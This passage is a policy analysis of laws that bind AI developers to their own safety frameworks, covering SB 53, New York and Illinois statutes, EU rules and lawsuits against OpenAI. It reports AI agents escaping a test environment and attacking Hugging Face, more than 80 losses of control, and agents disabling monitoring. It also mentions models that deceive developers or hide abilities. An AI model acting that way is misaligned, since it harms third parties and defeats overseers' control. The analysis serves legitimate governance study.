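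The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

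SB 53's ban on false statements is stricter in one respect than the LIBOR offence. A LIBOR submitter who sincerely held a foolish opinion was not lying. SB 53 exempts a developer's statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer who sincerely but unreasonably calls a model safe can still be in breach.

SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal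 authorities or certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. An employee who speaks frankly to an outside evaluator such as METR may therefore have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general.

### A standard the company writes

Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, safeguards, model weight security and use of outside evaluators. The company decides where the thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses one, and no official approves the framework. But the state can penalise the company for failing to follow it.

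When the law makes safety frameworks binding, a company faces more legal risk the more precise its promises are. Suppose one developer promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after three days of tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

The first developer could also easily avoid being bound by its promise by changing it to "where appropriate" one day and releasing the model the next. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. In its report on the model, it would have to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but nothing in the law would stop the release.

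Banks that used their own models to calculate capital requirements had a similar influence over the rule, but supervisors had to approve those models and the Basel accords fixed the formula. Capital law also set a minimum that banks could not change.

SB 53 still exposes a large developer without a framework to a fine, whereas xAI risked only embarrassment when it missed its promised date for a final framework in 2025. A large developer can no longer drop its framework, and it must explain any material revision. In the compliance inequality, the law adds a small expected penalty. It also makes it easier for outsiders to impose the social cost *s*, because they can compare what a company promised with what it reports.

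### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry against the stronger rules the sponsors wanted. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends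 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, Davis Polk notes.

Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. New York and Illinois copied California's main definitions almost word for word in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, respectively.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
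|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's main addition is an office inside its Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and add reporting requirements, and the large developers pay for it. Developers need its approval to report internal risks less often than every three months, while in California the developer sets any alternative schedule itself. The office could learn to judge frameworks by comparing them, as bank examiners compare banks with their peers, but the Act gives it no power to reject one.

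From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. According to the law firm Akerman, the other two states' laws lacked a clear mechanism for this. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

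The auditors check whether a company complies with its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. These audits should therefore catch a company that promises two weeks of testing and delivers three days, but they will not flag a company for promising very little.

Each company also chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and it forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one Anthropic runs with Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The attorney general can ask to see the audit report, but the company may redact that copy too.

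### California's auditor laws

California passed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether these organizations manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending those that fall short.

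Both the designation and the audit are voluntary for developers. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out any duty to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before developing or releasing a model. But if someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a company that expects lawsuits may want one.

The agency originally had until January 2028 to set its criteria. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and to complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a list of qualified auditors.

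### The European code of practice

The European Union first made controlling risk a legal duty, then invited companies to help describe how to meet it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

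The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers. The Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the same duties, while a signatory can point to the code. Signing is therefore only weak evidence that a company accepts those duties willingly.

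Under the safety chapter, a company still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable. But it must send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and it may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, and it must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A vague framework is riskier for a company in Europe than in California, because the Commission can object that the framework doesn't satisfy the Act.

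### The fines beside one company's revenue

The European fine can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission used the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be

3% × $400 billion = $12 billion

California's maximum for one violation, as a share of the same revenue, is

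$1 million / $400 billion = 0.00025%

Alphabet earns that much in about 79 seconds. The table also includes an invented company just above the $500 million threshold. It converts €15 million to dollars at $1.15 per euro.

| Maximum fine | Company with revenue of $500 million | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.00025%) |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.00075%) |
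| European Union | $17 million (3.5%) | $12 billion (3%) |

In California, prosecutors could seek a larger total fine by proving several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them. A company that ignores its framework for 100 days may have committed one violation or 100. Even 100 maximum fines would equal only about two hours of Alphabet's revenue.

Like the small fine in the brokerage example, the American fines are too small to deter a large company that cares only about money. The $1 million cap might even reassure executives, as the fine in Haifa may have reassured parents. Relying on the cap would be risky, however, because all three states leave a company's duties under other laws intact, and an official finding that the company broke its own safety promises would embarrass it far more than the fine would. The European maximum is large enough to deter on its own, if companies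 believe the Commission would impose anything close to it.

### Have the frameworks become weaker?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to remove promises it might break. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge looks like an example, because it came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

| Date | Change | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals | No binding duties on frameworks |
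| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders | No binding duties on frameworks |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers | European duties, but no fines yet |
| December 2025 | Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 | SB 53 signed but not in force |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and promised regular risk reports | SB 53 in force |

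The first two changes weakened a framework before any company could be fined for breaking one. The companies knew that legislation was likely and may have made the changes to prepare for it, but competition is a simpler explanation. OpenAI's new clause explicitly addressed what rivals might do.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation to its framework is what one would expect if a specific, binding text makes frameworks more complete. The European code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google had signed it only weeks earlier. But DeepMind's researchers had already published work on manipulation, so the company might have added it anyway.

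When Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's SB 53, it described its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its pause pledge, as a voluntary policy that could go beyond what the law required. If that distinction holds, breaking the pledge would not have violated the framework that California enforces, so Anthropic did not need to drop the pledge to avoid a fine. The problems it cited when it dropped the pledge, such as ambiguous tests and competition, had also been growing since before SB 53 existed.

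A court might reject the distinction. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as written protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the older policy fits that description. The ban on misleading statements also applies whichever document they appear in. Anthropic's lawyers may therefore have welcomed the removal of the pledge, even if they did not prompt it.

The more general danger is that companies will keep two sets of promises, a cautious one for regulators and a more ambitious one that they can change at will. Having two sets would not by itself make anyone less safe, since the ambitious promises were never enforceable. But readers could easily confuse the two, and over time staff might treat only the cautious promises as obligations.

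Five changes at three companies are too few to show whether the law crowds out stronger promises. A better test would compare large developers with similar ones that the laws do not cover, and count the specific promises in every version of their frameworks. It would also have to check what the companies did, because a vaguer promise matters less if the company continues the same testing.

### Which came first

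Parliament made LIBOR manipulation a specific crime after investigators had found years of it. The first AI bills came before there was much conduct to judge. Legislators debated SB 1047 in 2024, when most of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit had not yet published them.

By the time California passed SB 53, there was some evidence of poor adherence to voluntary safety frameworks. The legislature found that such frameworks were already an established practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Google's late safety report and xAI's missed deadlines in spring 2025 fit that finding, but they cannot have prompted the bill, which its sponsor had introduced that January.

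Of the later measures, only California's since September clearly respond to failures that the public had seen. CalMatters reports that Newsom's order followed the attacks by AI agents and a resignation at Anthropic that caused wide alarm. New York's final law came after Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, but the state was making its law milder at the time. Illinois adopted its audit requirement just before the attack on Hugging Face became known.

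SB 53 mostly turned a young and unevenly followed norm into law before the norm could become established or collapse. That makes crowding out harder to predict. Companies had followed the norm for only two years, so it may have had little moral force to lose, but it might also have grown stronger if left alone.

### Companies, states and Washington

Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet wanted uniform federal rules and lobbied against SB 53, as The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz considered some of the law's provisions thoughtful, but saw its "biggest danger" as the precedent it set for other states.

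Anthropic supported SB 53, although its head of policy, Jack Clark, agreed that federal standards remained essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Supporting the law was easier for Anthropic than it might have been for others, because Anthropic had already published a framework in 2023 and the law would make its rivals do the same. Some banks welcomed binding rules because of the same assurance argument, which is consistent with Anthropic's support having been sincere.

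In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to prevent such laws by including a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force for this purpose, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

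An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A state law stands unless the task force persuades a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress passes a law that overrides it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows California to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

The complaint about a patchwork is weak for the three state laws so far, because they share the same thresholds and much of the same wording. A developer can publish one framework on its website for all of them and report every incident within 72 hours. Illinois's audit is the main extra requirement. The complaint would be stronger if states set different technical standards, because a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. Overriding the state laws before Congress writes its own standard would leave developers with only voluntary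 promises again.

### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A company could then no longer satisfy the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The change would resemble the one in American banking in 1983, when Congress ordered regulators to set capital minimums.

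CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists more of the proposals:

- Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the law would cover more kinds of incident.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.
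- Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the government could limit the use of AI to design AI.

Assigning auditors responds to a problem that evaluators have admitted. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. Licensed auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois does not require this.

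The emergency shutdown is likely to be the most contested proposal. Officials could order a developer to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

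Unlike the regulator in the Bellaire case, California's officials would act first and defend their evidence afterwards. Acting first makes sense when a danger might spread within hours, but "compelling evidence" about a model's future behaviour could be hard to gather in time, and the developer would hold much of it. The power would therefore depend on the proposals for faster reporting and better access.

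None of this is binding yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign or veto them.

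## The first legal tests of AI developers' safety promises

California's SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required, which would violate the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

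The dispute was over OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which describes the safeguards the company expects its more capable models to need. The new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to its safety report, the company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

OpenAI added safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). These mainly guard against customers who want to misuse the model. The Midas Project was more concerned about the model itself, and argued that the framework also required protection against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The table sets out the two readings, based on *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

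| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the extra safeguards | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Whether the model met the condition | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | No, according to indirect tests and internal experts |
| Whether OpenAI broke its framework | Yes | No |

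The words "in conjunction with" come from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model having lacked autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no definitive test for this. It had assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability when the evidence was unclear, but it did not do the same for autonomy. In court, the state would normally have to prove a breach, so the lack of a good test would probably help OpenAI.

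SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance but not the duty to follow the framework, so a judge would still have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Companies would gain less from vague wording if judges treated frameworks the same way. A framework would hardly bind a company if judges accepted whatever the company later said it had meant.

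The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, for about two and a half days. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

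The incident prompted another accusation under the same framework. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development can continue. A company that decides for itself when a model is Critical can postpone these safeguards by delaying the decision, without denying that they are required.

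### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued the company on 16 November, as The Vanguard USA reported in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

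Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he had helped to clear its corporate restructuring in return for a binding security agreement, which included an internal committee to review each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributes this account to Politico. A regulator can thus make a safety promise binding without a new statute if the company needs the regulator's approval for something else.

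In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office chiefly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI had assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

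OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but the state calls it "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The warnings weaken any defence that nobody could have expected such an attack. However, a company can foresee a general danger without knowing that a particular test environment is weak, so the state's case will be stronger if it can prove that OpenAI missed specific signs.

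The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number comes from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been trivial, and the state complains that OpenAI would not give it the details needed to judge.

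OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. Other developers' incidents would not excuse OpenAI's, but they might help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

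No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### SB 53's place in the case

The complaint's title page cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The state requests a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million.

SB 53 could still matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The state can therefore base a claim on a breach of another statute. If the state relies on SB 53, a judge may have to interpret OpenAI's framework, and the decision would guide every other developer. The judge might also have to decide how much a company can change its framework's meaning by explaining it later.

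If the state does not rely on SB 53, it will probably be because older law is easier to use. The attack on Hugging Face may not meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Under older law, the state can argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading without proving that a catastrophe was likely or settling what the framework meant. Without a case under SB 53, the law's penalties would remain untested, and its main contribution might be the documents it requires companies to publish, which prosecutors can compare with what the companies did.

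### How a voluntary promise becomes deception

A company's statement can be deceptive even if no law required the company to make it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors need to show that a business practice is likely to mislead the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. This is easier than the prosecution's task in the LIBOR trials, where juries had to decide what Hayes and the submitters believed.

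Suppose a company writes on its website that staff monitor every test of its experimental models. The company didn't have to say this, but if customers can reasonably take it as fact and staff monitor only half the tests, the company may have broken the law. Its own records would then be evidence that it fell short of a standard it had set voluntarily.

A promise about the future is harder to use in this way. A company that pledges to pause and later announces that it has changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless it never meant to pause or implied that it could not withdraw the pledge. Courts also tend to dismiss general claims, such as "safety is our priority", because nobody can check them. The company with the most precise promises therefore runs the greatest legal risk, as it does under SB 53.

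OpenAI may also dispute that anyone was misled. A ChatGPT user might never have read about the company's test environments, and might not have cared. Hugging Face was harmed by an attack, not by trusting a statement on a website.

The nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A developer that had promised nothing could face the same claim, so it gives companies no reason to promise less.

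Others had used such arguments against OpenAI before California did. MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025) describes a private suit in Hawaii over the company's safety commitments. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance, among other things. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls California's case the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

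### What $2,500 per violation could mean

The penalty for each violation is small, but the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. The table multiplies $2,500 by the two named defendants. The customer numbers are hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
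|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each misled business customer | 10,000 | $50 million |
| Each misled user | 1 million | $5 billion |

A judge can set a penalty well below the maximum, and a total in the billions is unlikely. But an old consumer law could cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would, even though SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times as large.

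The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. The order on testing might matter more than the money, since OpenAI could not revise a court order the way it can revise its own framework.

### Suits and inquiries beyond OpenAI

Four civil society groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they rely on the same consumer law as California but ask only for court orders, not penalties. They aim to "freeze models", according to a headline from Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

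The groups make more use of the companies' warnings than California does. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could destroy humanity, and Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The groups believe the companies know that their systems are dangerous and have no realistic plan to control them.

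This differs from relying on a broken promise, which can show that a company misled people. An honest warning can show only that the company knew of a risk. That knowledge matters, but it does not prove that going ahead was unfair, and many of the worst harms in the groups' complaint have not happened. A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property through the practice it complains about. That may be hard for a campaign group to prove, though California itself does not have to show such a loss.

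The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is also investigating. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. An inquiry is not an accusation, but the FTC has often turned companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. For example, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and bound the company to an order in 2012. In 2019 it obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook for allegedly violating that order.

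### Disclosure or silence

Liability can make a company more careful, but it can also make it more secretive. Suppose an incident costs a company *D* in penalties and reputation if it reports the incident itself. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that someone else finds out, and the company then pays *D* plus an extra cost *H* for having hidden it. Reporting is cheaper when

*D* < *q* × (*D* + *H*)

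If outsiders would discover half of all hidden incidents, the added penalty for hiding one (*H*) has to exceed the penalty for the incident itself (*D*) to make disclosure the better choice. If they would discover one in five, *H* has to be more than four times *D*. Large penalties for incidents therefore encourage developers to hide them, unless hiding is punished much more heavily or is much more likely to be discovered. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery (*q*). SB 53 adds to *H* by penalising late reports, but only for the few kinds of incident it covers.

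OpenAI's conduct fits neither prediction neatly. On 16 September, after California had opened its investigation, it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. In early October it reported that some of its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. California used both reports in its complaint.

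The threat of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publishing damaging findings. But the state says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects to be sued might well keep describing its problems in general terms while withholding details that would help a plaintiff. OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and the state has an interest in saying it was.

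Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete before the first suit over the cyberattacks. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers often revealed incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI had not published the total of more than 80. It became public through legal pressure, when OpenAI gave it to the attorney general, who put it in a complaint.

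It is too early to see what the November suits have changed. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators on the day California sued, but the company must have negotiated those arrangements earlier. Other developers' reactions may be more informative. They have seen a prosecutor quote a rival's safety reports against it, and if they now disclose incidents later or in less detail, the lawsuit may be part of the reason.

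Another case could make it easier for AI developers to disclose less. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling on appeal could also undermine other transparency laws. Prosecutors could still punish false statements about safety, but developers could protect themselves by saying less about it, much as banks could avoid the LIBOR rules by leaving the panel.
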